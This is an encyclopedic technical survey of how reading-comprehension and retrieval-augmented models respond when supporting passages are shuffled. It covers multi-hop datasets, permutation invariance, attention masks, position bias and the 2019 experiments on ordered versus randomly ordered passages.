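# Order sensitivity in reading-comprehension models: what happens when supporting passages are shuffled

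## Readers, supporting passages and the idea of a shuffling test

In natural language processing, reading comprehension is the task of answering a question from text supplied with it. A model that does this, called a reader, works from the passages it is given and does not search for them itself. In many working systems, a separate component called the retriever picks passages from a large collection and adds them to the reader's input, an arrangement known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Older readers marked where the answer starts and ends in the text, while large language models write the answer out.

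When a reader's input passages are independent documents, their order should not affect the answer, but rearranging them often changes accuracy. Order sensitivity is any change in a reader's answers or accuracy when the same passages appear in a different order, and a shuffling test checks for it. Since 2019, researchers have used these tests to find out whether readers combine facts across passages or reach their answers some other way.

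The tests mostly rely on multi-hop questions, which are meant to require facts from two or more passages. Each fact is one hop. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of asking which team the most valuable player of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic plays for. One passage describes this college basketball tournament and names Buddy Hield as its most valuable player. Another describes Hield as a Bahamian professional with the Sacramento Kings, his team in the October 2017 copy of Wikipedia used for the dataset. Both are supporting passages, meaning that the dataset marks them as needed for the answer. The tournament passage is the context passage, because it identifies the linking entity, Hield, and the passage on Hield is the answer passage. The context passage followed by the answer passage forms the reasoning chain. Forward order follows this chain, and backward order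 reverses it.

We can now add a distractor, a passage that the question does not need. Here it is an invented passage about a Denver Nuggets player. Without it, the input would mention only one professional team, and a reader could answer "Sacramento Kings" simply because the question asks for a team. That would be a shortcut, a way of reaching the right answer without the reasoning that the question was written to require. *Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) describes this weakness in questions that ask "which sports team". With the Nuggets player present, the reader needs Hield's name to choose between the two teams.

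### Three datasets and two scores

HotpotQA, the source of the Hield question, has about 113,000 questions. Crowd workers wrote each one while looking at two Wikipedia paragraphs, usually a pair joined by a hyperlink. In the standard "distractor" version, the reader receives those two paragraphs shuffled together with eight others retrieved by a search on the question. Not every question has a chain. Yang and colleagues classified 100 by hand and found that 42 worked like the Hield question, while 27 compared two entities, such as two bands by size, and so had no natural first hop.

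Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced 2WikiMultihopQA in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*. They generated its 192,606 questions by filling templates from Wikidata, a database of subject-relation-object facts. They also used 28 logical rules, such as "a father's father is a grandfather", to phrase some two-step questions as a single relation. Each question comes with ten shuffled paragraphs. Two are supporting, or four when the question compares the results of two reasoning chains.

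*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) contains roughly 25,000 questions that take up to four hops to answer. Each joins single-hop questions in which the answer to one appears in the next, and comes with 20 paragraphs. The dataset excludes pairs whose second question a trained model could still answer with the linking name blanked out ("which team does ___ play for?"). Only 26.5% of the second questions passed this filter.

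Two scores recur in this literature, and both go back to *SQuAD* (2016), a dataset of questions on single Wikipedia passages. Exact match gives one point if the output equals an accepted answer and zero otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Both ignore punctuation and articles. Suppose the accepted answer is "Sacramento Kings" and the reader returns "the Sacramento Kings of the NBA". Without articles that leaves four words, two of them correct, so precision is 2/4. Both words of the accepted answer are there, so recall is 2/2. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum:

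F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

Exact match for the same output is 0, and "Denver Nuggets" scores 0 on both measures. A reordering that only changes where the reader cuts off its answer can lower a question's exact match by a full point and its F1 by a third of a point, even though both answers name the right team.

### Permutation invariance

A reader has permutation invariance if it gives the same output for every ordering of the same passages. Write q for the question, P = (p₁, …, pₙ) for the list of passages, and π(P) for the same list rearranged by a permutation π. The condition is

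f(q, P) = f(q, π(P)) for every π.

*Deep Sets* (2017), a paper on neural networks whose inputs are sets, defines the same property for functions in general. The property must hold for every ordering of the input, and the number of orderings grows quickly. Three passages have 6 orderings, HotpotQA's ten have 3,628,800, and MuSiQue's twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so experiments on full inputs have to sample orderings or pick a few informative ones.

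*Towards Order Fairness* (2026) requires the model's probabilities for the possible answers to stay the same across orderings, which is stricter than requiring the same final answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, set a much weaker requirement, that the score over a whole dataset stay about the same. For example, if a reader gets only the first of two questions right under one ordering and only the second under another, its accuracy is 50% both times. The mean order effect, the difference in average accuracy between the orderings, is therefore zero, but the flip rate, the share of questions whose answer changes, is 100%.

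A reader given independent documents should ideally return the same answer whatever their order. The passage on Hield names his team whether or not a tournament report comes before it. A retriever usually ranks passages by estimated relevance, but that ranking carries information about the search rather than about basketball. All three datasets present their paragraphs in no meaningful order.

A model's answers should not be invariant to order when the order carries part of the content. In a story, "he left the next spring" depends on earlier text for both "he" and "next". Similarly, if two undated reports describe a player's transfers and only their sequence shows which is later, swapping them changes the correct answer to "where does he play now?" If each report includes its date, the answer should stay the same in either order. *In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models*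 (2024) and *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) both describe methods that take order into account by selecting the relevant pieces of a long document and then restoring their original order instead of ranking them by relevance. A question can also refer to order directly. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) tested models that take both text and images. They had to exclude 52 of the 70 items in one image dataset because the question or its answer options mentioned an image's position.

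### Where order enters a model

Older readers, including the baseline that Yang and colleagues built for HotpotQA, contain recurrent layers. A recurrent layer processes tokens (words or pieces of words) one at a time and updates a vector at each step, hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the current token. When the layer reaches "Sacramento Kings", the vector holds traces of the tournament only in forward order, because only then has the layer already processed that passage. Many such readers add a second pass from the end of the text to the beginning, so the vectors also reflect later text, but they still change when the passages are swapped.

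Transformers, the architecture of BERT (a widely used 2018 language model) and nearly all current large language models, use attention instead of recurrence. Each token's new vector is a weighted average over other tokens, with weights that depend on how well the tokens match. An average doesn't depend on order, so unrestricted attention on its own would treat a text as a bag of words. The position encoding adds order information by marking where each token is. BERT has a vector for each place in the input, up to 512, while XLNet, a 2019 model, encodes the distance between tokens. Swapping the two Hield passages gives "Sacramento" a new place number in BERT and a new distance from the tournament report in XLNet. We can't simply remove the position encoding, because the model would also lose the order of the words inside each passage.

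The remaining route is the causal mask. Most large language models generate text from left to right, and under this rule a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. BERT has no such rule, and neither does the part of Flan-T5 (a Google model family) that encodes the input; their attention is bidirectional. With the question placed last, the difference looks like this:

| Order of passages | Attention | Tokens in the Hield passage can attend to | Tokens in the tournament passage can attend to |
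|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, Nuggets player, Hield | Causal | Both other passages | Neither other passage |
| Hield, Nuggets player, tournament | Causal | Neither other passage | Both other passages |
| Either order | Bidirectional | Both other passages and the question | Both other passages and the question |

When the passages are in backward order, a model with a causal mask computes its vectors for "Sacramento Kings" without access to the tournament report, and later tokens can use those vectors but not change them. The question is still answerable because Hield's name in the tournament passage can attend back to the passage about him, and the question's tokens come last and can attend to everything. The swap changes the earliest point in the input where the model can combine the two facts. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2025) shows this in attention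 maps for a question whose chain runs from the tenth document to the fifth. The fifth document attends to the tenth in Flan-T5 but cannot in Qwen 2.5, which is a causal model.

In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) moved the passage in multiple-choice prompts from before the question and answer options to after them. Accuracy fell by an average of 14.7 percentage points across 21 causal models, compared with 2.3 for Flan-T5 and practically nothing for BERT and its relatives. Because these families differ in much besides their attention masks, a further experiment gives stronger evidence that the mask matters. With the passage still first, blocking attention from the options to the passage cut accuracy from 69.3% to 42.5%. Swapping two passages that both precede the question is a milder change, and there is no reason to expect it to have such a large effect.

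### Two protocols

The simpler way to run a shuffling test is to leave the reader unchanged and reorder the passages only at test time. Huang and colleagues do this, and even the readers they fine-tune see the passages in MuSiQue's original order during training. The method suits large commercial models, which outsiders can query but seldom retrain, and it measures how a finished reader responds to a change in order. Its weakness is that a reader whose training always put the passage about the tournament before the one about the player may do badly on the reverse order merely because it is new.

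Alternatively, the experimenter can train a separate reader on each ordering and test it on that same ordering, as Wang and colleagues did in 2019 with ordered and randomly ordered passages. No reader is then tested on an unfamiliar order, so the comparison shows whether a reader can learn to exploit a fixed one. A reader could do this without reasoning. If the passages always follow the chain, the answer is always in the second passage, and the reader can learn to look there. Training runs also differ somewhat by chance, so the experimenter needs repeated runs to confirm a small gap between separately trained readers.

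### What a drop can mean

Suppose a reader answers "Sacramento Kings" in forward order and "Denver Nuggets" in backward order, and its accuracy over a whole dataset is a few points lower in backward order. One explanation is that the reader follows the chain in reading order, taking Hield's name from the tournament passage and using it on the text that comes next. If so, the effect should appear on questions that have a chain but not on comparisons, and it should depend on which supporting passage comes first, not on where the pair appears in the input.

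The reader may instead have learned where answers usually appear. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, trained BERT on only those SQuAD questions whose answer lies in the first sentence of the passage. It reached an F1 of 85.8 on test questions of the same kind and 12.1 on all others. Shuffling the sentences of the training passages recovered most of the lost performance, as one would expect if the model had learned the habit from the data. These were single-passage questions with no chain to follow, so reliance on position alone can lower F1 by far more than a few points. Huang and colleagues checked their multi-hop training data for a similar bias and found practically no correlation between passage order and chain order.

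Position bias is a tendency to use a passage more or less depending on its place in the input, regardless of its content. It can exist even when answers are not placed in any regular pattern, because the mask and the position encoding already treat positions differently. It is also easily mistaken for chain-following. In forward order, the Hield passage, which holds the answer, comes last, right next to the question. Backward order moves it to the far end, so a fall in accuracy could come from the broken chain or from the answer's new position. Comparing "tournament, Hield, Nuggets player" with "Nuggets player, Hield, tournament" keeps the answer passage in the middle, but the tournament passage still moves from first to last. The distance between passages may matter too, and *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) examines whether accuracy depends on the supporting passages' absolute positions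 or on the gap between them.

Last, the reader may be unstable under any change of input, without preferring one order over another. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) draws on earlier work that distinguishes this kind of sensitivity from position bias. Some of the instability appears even when the prompt is identical. Paruchuri and colleagues estimate that part by running one ordering six times, then subtract the resulting flip rate from the flip rate across different orderings. A substantial excess remained, but the check covered two Gemini models and eight combinations of model and test, only two of which reordered text passages. Repeating a prompt also doesn't show how the model would react to some other trivial edit. Swapping two distractors is a better control for that, because it leaves the chain and the answer's position unchanged. If answers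 flip as often after that swap as after swapping the supporting passages, the order of the chain does not explain the flips.

Accuracy that stays the same in every order is also hard to interpret. The reader may be connecting Hield to the tournament wherever the two passages stand, or it may never use the tournament passage. Without the Nuggets player in the passages, a reader could return the only professional team mentioned and be right in every order. A reader that remembered Hield's career from training would also be right in every order. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that people do not need the full chain of paragraphs for 80% of HotpotQA questions, and reordering the chain should have little effect on such questions. Shuffling alone cannot distinguish a reader that follows the chain from one that doesn't, but changing the content can. If the Nuggets player's name replaces Hield's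 in the tournament report, a reader that follows the chain has to answer "Denver Nuggets", whichever passage comes first.

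## Training readers on ordered and on randomly ordered passages

Wang and colleagues tested in 2019 whether the readers of the time combined facts from several passages. They compared readers that received the whole reasoning chain with readers that received only the answer passage. They reasoned that the extra passage should clearly raise a reader's score if the questions need facts from both passages and the reader can combine them. They also gave readers the two passages in random order, so the experiment also tests the effect of shuffling.

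### Recovering the chain

HotpotQA marks the two supporting passages for each question but doesn't record which comes first. Wang and colleagues inferred the order from the text, reasoning that a chain must end at a passage containing the answer. If only one of the two passages contains the answer, that passage comes second. In the Hield example, "Sacramento Kings" appears only in the passage on Hield, so the tournament report comes first.

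When both passages contain the answer, the one that mentions the other's title comes first. Each passage is the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article, so its title names its subject. Suppose the tournament report also mentioned that Hield later joined the Sacramento Kings. The report would still come first, because it contains the title "Buddy Hield" and the passage on Hield does not contain the tournament's title. Wang and colleagues discarded questions where each passage mentioned the other's title, because the rule gives no order for them. They also left out comparison questions, which make up 1,487 of the 7,405 questions in HotpotQA's development set, according to Asai, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) in *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering*.

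Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered chains are only approximately correct. The rule orders any pair of passages in which only one contains the answer, even if neither passage leads to the other. In the hand count by Yang and colleagues, 31 of 100 questions were neither comparisons nor built like the Hield question. Many of these could pass the rule without having a real first hop, in which case "ordered" means only that the passage containing the answer comes last.

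The rule also works only for pairs of passages. *Baleen* (2021), a paper on retrieval, describes a version for longer chains. This version puts the only passage that contains the answer last, then picks the passage whose title best matches the question. It adds that passage's text to the question and repeats the search for the next hop.

### Three conditions

Each reader received the question with the answer passage alone, with both passages in forward order, or with both in random order. There were no distractors. Wang and colleagues trained and tested each reader separately in each condition.

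They used two existing models. HotpotReader is the recurrent baseline that came with HotpotQA, and it uses attention to match the words of the question with the words of the passages. BERT takes the question and passages as one sequence. The scores were:

| Reader | Passages | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotReader | Answer passage alone | 55.07 | 70.00 |
| HotpotReader | Forward order | 55.17 | 70.75 |
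| HotpotReader | Random order | 52.23 | 69.80 |
| BERT | Answer passage alone | 64.08 | 77.86 |
| BERT | Forward order | 65.03 | 79.15 |
| BERT | Random order | 59.18 | 75.27 |

Adding the context passage in forward order raised BERT's F1 by 1.29 points. Wang and colleagues also express this as a share of the remaining error, the distance from a perfect score:

(79.15 − 77.86) / (100 − 77.86) = 1.29 / 22.14 ≈ 5.8%

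The same calculation for HotpotReader gives 0.75 / 30.00, or 2.5%. Wang and colleagues concluded that the models were learning less multi-hop reasoning than people had thought.

However, even a perfect reasoner might gain little from the context passage here. To find Hield's team among many passages, a reader must first learn from the tournament report that Hield is the player in question. When the experimenters supply only the passage on Hield, they have already made this first hop, and the reader can return the only team mentioned. The context passage can help only where the answer passage offers several plausible answers and the first fact decides between them. The small gain is therefore weak evidence that the readers couldn't combine facts.

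More surprisingly, BERT scored 3.88 F1 points lower in the random condition than in forward order, and 2.59 points lower than with the answer passage alone, even though the randomly ordered pair includes that passage. HotpotReader's F1 was only 0.95 points below its forward-order score and 0.20 points below its score with the answer passage alone.

To explain this, Wang and colleagues trained BERT to tell which passage in a pair was the context and which contained the answer. It was right 87.43% of the time. They took the errors as further evidence that existing models lack a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to process the passages as a chain.

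### Query reformulation and co-matching

People can answer many HotpotQA questions without the full chain, and if the questions don't need the context passage, no reader could gain much from it. Wang and colleagues knew of this problem, so they tried two methods designed to use the context passage, to see whether a better reader would gain more.

Both methods start from a vector for each word: qᵢ in the question, cₖ in the context passage and pⱼ in the answer passage.

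Query reformulation changes the question after reading the context passage. For each question word, the reader first computes a weighted average aᵢ of the context passage's vectors, giving more weight to words that match. It then mixes this into the question word:

mᵢ = γ qᵢ + (1 − γ) tanh(W[qᵢ; aᵢ; qᵢ − aᵢ])

W is a learned matrix, the square brackets join vectors end to end, and tanh maps each number to between −1 and 1. The model computes the gate γ from the same vectors. Its value lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the original word vector to keep. Finally, the reader matches the new question vectors against the answer passage and predicts where the answer starts and ends. In the Hield example, the vectors for "most valuable player" could take on information about Hield before the reader matches them against the passage about him.

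Co-matching leaves the question as it is and compares each word of the answer passage with both other texts:

uⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢⱼ qᵢ and vⱼ = Σₖ βₖⱼ cₖ

The weights α and β are larger for words that match pⱼ better, and they sum to 1 for each word j. So uⱼ summarises the part of the question relevant to word j, and vⱼ does the same for the context passage. A recurrent layer runs over the joined vectors [uⱼ; vⱼ], and the reader predicts the start and end of the answer from that layer's output. The reader can then use both the question and the tournament report when it processes the word "Kings". In the BERT version, BERT first processes all three texts together, and co-matching operates on its output.

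| Reader | Passages | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotReader with query reformulation | Forward order | 56.89 | 71.69 |
| HotpotReader with co-matching | Answer passage twice | 55.00 | 70.23 |
| HotpotReader with co-matching | Forward order | 59.45 | 74.26 |
| BERT with a boundary marker | Forward order | 65.31 | 79.49 |
| BERT with co-matching | Forward order | 66.97 | 80.77 |

Query reformulation added 0.94 F1 points to HotpotReader's forward-order score, and co-matching added 3.51. Co-matching in forward order scored 4.26 points higher than plain HotpotReader given only the answer passage. The paper's introduction gives this gain as 3.88, which doesn't match its table. For BERT, the corresponding gain was 2.91 points, or 13.1% of the remaining error. Part of that gain came from marking the boundary between the passages, which alone raised BERT's score from 79.15 to 79.49.

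Co-matching adds parameters, so HotpotReader might have improved only because it was larger. To check, Wang and colleagues gave the co-matching reader the answer passage twice, with one copy in place of the context passage. Its F1 was 70.23, practically the same as plain HotpotReader's 70.00. Replacing the duplicate with the real context passage raised F1 by 4.03 points. This is the experiment's best evidence that the context passage contains useful information, because the model and the location of the answer are the same in both runs. Wang and colleagues report this control only for HotpotReader.

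The gain could still come from something simpler than following a chain. Because of how the chains were recovered, the context passage usually doesn't contain the answer. A reader that compares the two passages word by word could therefore learn to rule out names that appear in both, such as Hield's, leaving fewer candidates. A test could replace the context passage with another that names Hield but is unrelated to the question. If the gain remained, the reader would not be using the fact that links Hield to the tournament.

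### A lost clue to where the answer is

Wang and colleagues treat the low scores in random order as a failure to use the reasoning chain, but random order also removes a position cue. In forward order, a reader can learn to look in the second passage, and a reader given only the answer passage has no other passage to search. Only the random condition requires the reader to work out which passage holds the answer, and there the context passage can act as a distractor.

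Readers of both types learn such cues easily. Ko and colleagues also ran their first-sentence experiment on BiDAF, an older reader that uses attention similar to HotpotReader's. It scored 72.9 F1 on questions with the answer in the first sentence and 4.3 on the rest, a drop almost as large as BERT's.

A rough calculation shows whether the lost cue could be large enough. Suppose BERT in the random condition turned to the wrong passage for a share w of the questions and scored zero on them, but kept its forward-order average on the others. Then

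79.15 × (1 − w) = 75.27, so w ≈ 4.9%

The order classifier was wrong on 12.57% of pairs, more than twice this share. A classifier error need not lead to a reader error, because the reader can also identify an answer by its content. But the lost cue could explain the whole drop in F1 without any change in how the reader reasons.

The exact-match scores fit this explanation less well. If a reader replaces an exactly right answer with a completely wrong one, its score on that question falls from 1 to 0 on both measures. If its earlier answer was only partly right, only its F1 falls. Turning to the wrong passage should therefore lower F1 at least as much as exact match. But BERT lost 5.85 points of exact match and 3.88 of F1, and HotpotReader lost 2.94 and 0.95. Some answers in the random condition must still have shared words with the correct ones, as "the Sacramento Kings of the NBA" does.

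It isn't clear why random order would make readers worse at choosing where an answer begins and ends. They may have lost a cue that the order provided, or the chain linking one passage to the next. Chance may also have played a part, since Wang and colleagues give one score per condition and no measure of variation between training runs. HotpotReader's differences in F1 are small enough for such variation to matter.

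BERT's design also does little to explain why it would need forward order for reasoning, since its bidirectional attention can connect the two passages in either order. The order changes the passages' position encodings, but a reader trained on a fixed backward order could adapt to those.

### Controls that could separate the two explanations

The most direct control would be to train and test a reader with the answer passage always first. This reverses the chain but keeps the answer in a predictable place. If BERT scored about 79 F1, as it did in forward order, the position cue would explain the drop. If it stayed near 75, the forward direction itself would seem to matter.

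Another option is to keep the random order but label each passage as "context" or "answer". The labels would then indicate each passage's role in place of its position. If the score recovered to the forward-order level, that would again suggest that the drop came from losing position as a cue. The boundary marker in the BERT experiment separates the passages but doesn't identify their roles.

Co-matching would need to be changed before it could be run on randomly ordered passages as a third control. Its formulas produce one output for each word of the second passage, so it can only return an answer from that passage. If the passages were in the wrong order, it would miss most answers regardless of its reasoning ability. A fairer version would run the comparison in both directions and keep the answer with the higher confidence score.

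Wang and colleagues report none of these controls. They do suggest checking for reasoning by building a small test set with human-labelled reasoning chains and scoring a reader's predicted chain along with its answer. This would show whether the reader can identify the right passages in the right order, but it could still predict the chain correctly and find the answer by a shortcut.

### Fixed placement in newer readers

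The closest modern counterpart is *Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026). Liao, Deng and Ren also trained a separate reader for each arrangement of the passages, this time by fine-tuning language models. However, they kept the distractors in the input and moved the supporting passages as a group. Their results therefore concern where the supporting passages are, not whether their order follows the reasoning chain.

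In a small test on HotpotQA, they fine-tuned a model with about one billion parameters on 500 questions per arrangement:

| Place of the supporting passages | F1 |
|---|---|
| Original order of the dataset | 37.9 |
| Random places | 39.6 |
| Middle | 40.1 |
| End | 44.3 |
| Beginning | 53.9 |

The reader did best when the supporting passages were always at the beginning, scoring 14.3 points higher than with random placement. Always putting them in the middle gained only half a point, so a predictable position can't be the whole explanation. The middle may be harder to learn because the passages before it vary in length. Liao and colleagues also conclude that position alone does not fully explain the results.

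They also tested readers on an arrangement that differed from the one in training. These readers were larger and had 4,000 training questions each. Every cell gives F1, with the training arrangement before the arrow and the test arrangement after it:

| Reader and dataset | Original → original | Original → support first | Support first → original | Support first → support first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
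| 3B model, HotpotQA | 71.9 | 72.1 | 42.7 | 73.3 |
| 14B model, HotpotQA | 78.0 | 80.6 | 65.9 | 80.6 |
| 14B model, MuSiQue | 58.1 | 57.3 | 29.6 | 65.1 |

On HotpotQA, training and testing the 3B model with the supporting passages first gained only 1.4 points over using the original order for both. But when the model trained that way was tested on the original order, it lost 30.6 points. Separately trained readers can therefore score about the same even if one depends heavily on position. In the 2019 experiment, then, HotpotReader's drop of 0.95 F1 points in random order doesn't show that its forward-order version ignored position. Testing that version on backward pairs would have been more informative.

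On HotpotQA, the 14B model trained in the original order reached 80.6 when the supporting passages came first at test time, so it didn't need training on the new arrangement. On MuSiQue, the same change helped only the 14B model trained on it. Some of the original-order MuSiQue inputs were too long and were cut off at the end, but the benefit of putting the supporting passages first remained when Liao and colleagues counted only questions whose supporting text was fully visible in both arrangements.

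### Order in other trained systems

Other work from 2019 and 2020 compared ways of selecting or connecting passages, which is related to shuffling a reader's input but not the same. *Explore, Propose, and Assemble* (Jiang, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) presents a system for WikiHop, a dataset of multiple-choice questions over several documents. The system builds chains of documents and proposes an answer from the last document in each, while attending to the earlier ones. Without that attention, accuracy fell from 64.7% to 63.3%.

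This resembles the comparison between the full chain and the answer passage alone, and the effect is similarly small. It is also not clear evidence of multi-hop reasoning, because the attention added 1.1 points on questions that annotators had marked as needing several documents and 1.0 on those that needed only one.

*Multi-hop Question Answering via Reasoning Chains* (Chen, Lin and Durrett, 2019) compared two ways of choosing sentences for a BERT reader. One picked them in sequence, each choice depending on the last, and the other scored every sentence independently. Picking in sequence gave 69.7 F1 on HotpotQA, against 68.3 for independent scoring, and 56.0 against 54.3 on a harder subset. On WikiHop, accuracy was nearly equal, at 72.4% and 72.1%. The two methods can pass different sentences to the reader, so these differences don't show how reordering the same sentences would affect the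 reader's answers.

Order has a much larger effect on retrievers that search one hop at a time. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Answering Complex Open-Domain Questions with Multi-Hop Dense Retrieval*, trained a retriever to find a first passage, add it to the question and search again. They ordered the training passages by the same answer and title rules as in the 2019 experiment. When they ignored order in training, recall for the top two passages fell from 65.9% to 17.6%, below the 25.2% of a retriever that searches only once. This makes sense because the question about the tournament doesn't contain Hield's name. The retriever has to get the name from the first passage before it can search for the second, whereas a reader that already has both passages doesn't need to search.

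Forward order is also not always best for finding a chain. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Recover Reasoning Chains for Multi-Hop Question Answering via Cooperative Games*, built a model that picks out the two supporting passages when the answer is already known. It recovered 84.7% of pairs when it chose the answer passage first, and 77.1% when it started with the context passage. Only about two passages per question were candidates for the answer passage, so starting there narrowed the search. Feng and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2019 experiment, cite that experiment as showing that order is important in question answering. It showed that BERT scored lower in random order, but not that the chain was the reason.

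Asai and colleagues cite the same experiment to support the claim that interaction between paragraphs is crucial for multi-hop reasoning. The co-matching results give this claim some support, but plain BERT, which already lets the passages interact, gained only 1.29 F1 points from the context passage. In their own system, a retriever follows links from one paragraph to the next and passes the resulting path to a BERT reader. They constructed the correct training paths for HotpotQA's multi-hop questions with the answer paragraph last.

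In a system like this, position can be a useful cue if the retriever reliably puts the answer paragraph last. But a reader that relies on it may make mistakes when the retriever gets the order wrong or another component rearranges the passages.

*GenSco* (2024) also arranges passages in the order of the reasoning chain, but puts them in a large language model's prompt. On 250 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, shuffling the passages lowered F1 from 49.92 to 47.33 for one version of the method and from 52.86 to 45.70 for another.

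## What sentence shuffling and passage removal show about the questions

The order of a reasoning chain should matter only for questions that need the chain. To find out which questions do, researchers use ablations, in which they shuffle the sentences of a text or delete a passage that the question supposedly requires, then check whether the model still answers correctly.

### What an ablation can prove

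Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, set out the logic. They start from a skill, such as following how one sentence leads to the next, and remove the information that the skill would use. Write x for a question with its text, y for the correct answer, f for the reader and σ for the change to the input. If

f(x) = y and f(σ(x)) = y,

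then the question doesn't require the skill, because at least one reader has solved it without that information.

A wrong answer after the change proves much less. It shows that this reader failed on this input, but another reader might succeed, and so might the same reader with different training. When Sugawara and colleagues shuffled the words within each HotpotQA sentence at test time, F1 fell from 63.6 to 43.1. When they also trained the reader on shuffled words, it scored 66.8, more than on normal text. The first result therefore didn't show that the questions need word order. (To keep the answer whole, they had cut each sentence into pieces as long as the answer, and the cuts may have helped the trained reader find where it begins and ends.)

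A model can also guess correctly after an ablation. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the same reader answered 52.7% correctly with the text and 40.3% without it, while random guessing would give about 25%. Inferring that the removed information wasn't needed is therefore safer for a whole dataset, after allowing for guessing, than for a single question.

### Sentences in random order

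Sugawara and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large, the larger of the two standard BERT models, on ten datasets, then shuffled the sentences at test time with five random seeds. Scores fell by an average of 4.6% of their original value, or about 5.1% without SWAG, whose single-sentence texts can't be changed by shuffling. The score on the original SQuAD fell by only 1.3%, from 91.5 to 90.3 F1, so most of the SQuAD questions that BERT-large can answer don't depend on sentence order.

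Shuffling sentences lowered F1 on HotpotQA by 15.6%, from 63.6 to 53.7. The experiment mixed the sentences of all ten paragraphs, about 48 in an average input. In a random ordering of 48 sentences, a given sentence has a 1/48 chance, or about 2%, of being followed by the same sentence as before, so shuffling breaks up practically every paragraph. Suppose the passage on Hield named him in its first sentence and continued "He plays for the Sacramento Kings". After shuffling, the second sentence might follow one about the Nuggets player, and "he" would then seem to mean the wrong man. Moving whole passages leaves such links intact, so the drop in F1 doesn't show that multi-hop questions need their passages in order.

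Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, also shuffled sentences at test time. They used the smaller BERT-base and five datasets, none of them designed around multi-hop questions:

| Dataset | Average words per text | Original F1 | Shuffled F1 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 96 | 73.5 | 64.5 | 88% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 120 | 75.6 | 70.5 | 93% |
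| QuAC | 395 | 33.3 | 32.4 | 97% |
| NewsQA | 709 | 60.1 | 48.2 | 80% |
| TriviaQA | 746 | 58.7 | 38.7 | 66% |

Sen and Saffari suggest that shuffling does more harm in longer texts, since NewsQA and TriviaQA lost the most. But length can't be the whole explanation. Natural Questions has the shortest texts and lost more than SQuAD, while QuAC's texts are over three times as long as SQuAD's and it lost the least. QuAC's score had little room to fall, since it was already low and the reader got 20.2 F1 there without seeing the question. Length doesn't fully predict the BERT-large results either. DuoRC, which asks about film plots, has texts twice as long as those of the conversational dataset CoQA, but its score fell by 4.0% and CoQA's by 6.8%.

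Part of the length effect may come from the model's input limit. BERT-base took at most 384 tokens at a time. An average SQuAD text fits within that limit, but an average TriviaQA text needs at least four overlapping windows. Together the windows cover the whole text, but the model processes them separately, so shuffling can move two sentences it needs together into different windows. HotpotQA has the same problem, with about 1,200 tokens per input and a 512-token window. Repeating the test with a model that can process the whole text at once would show how much of the drop remains.

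The size of the drop also depends on the model. On SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions, BERT-base lost 5.1 points and BERT-large only 1.2. BERT-large's F1 fell from 82.6 to 78.4 on answerable questions but rose from 79.9 to 81.9 on unanswerable ones, which partly offset the loss. Both changes apparently occurred because the model declined to answer more often.

### Answers that are always in the same place

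Shuffling sentences also moves the answer, which lowers the score of a model that has learned to expect answers in certain positions. Sen and Saffari take their results to show that models don't rely on position. The small losses on SQuAD and QuAC support this, but scores on TriviaQA fell by a third, and reliance on position could be part of the reason.

Models can learn to rely heavily on where answers appear in a passage. When Ko and colleagues trained BERT only on questions answered in the first sentence, it scored 37.5 F1 on SQuAD's full development set. Training on the same number of randomly drawn questions gave 85.1, so the small training set did not cause the low score. Shuffling the sentences in the first-sentence training set raised BERT's score to 81.9. XLNet, which uses distance-based position encoding, did only somewhat better than BERT, scoring 45.3 after first-sentence training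 and 88.3 after random sampling.

Ko and colleagues don't consider shuffling a real solution, because a reader can't learn to reason across sentences from scrambled text. Their alternative leaves the text intact and supplies the position cue separately during training:

p̂ᵢ = softmax(log pᵢ + g · log bᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the reader's probability that the answer starts at word i, log bᵢ is a score based only on where answers appear in the training data, and g is a learned weight. For the first-sentence data, log bᵢ is 1 in the first sentence and 0 elsewhere. The weight averaged 7.42, which favours each first-sentence word by a factor of e^7.42, or about 1,700. Since the formula already accounts for the answer's position, the reader gains little by learning it. At test time, predictions use only pᵢ, and F1 was 81.6.

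BERT trained on all of SQuAD showed no such position bias. It scored 88.7 F1 when the answer was in the first sentence and 88.6 when it was elsewhere, which fits the small effect of shuffling on that dataset.

### Questions that need only one passage

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019), Min, Wallace and colleagues tested whether HotpotQA questions need two passages by building a reader that can't combine them. Their single-paragraph BERT takes the question with one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, it produces an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It then returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest score. It reached 67.1 F1 on the development set, while the best system they list scored 69.8 on the hidden test set.

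Single-paragraph BERT is also permutation-invariant. It processes each paragraph separately, so all 3,628,800 orderings give the same answer. In a shuffling test, its mean order effect and flip rate would both be zero, as they would for an ideal reader that follows the chain wherever the passages are.

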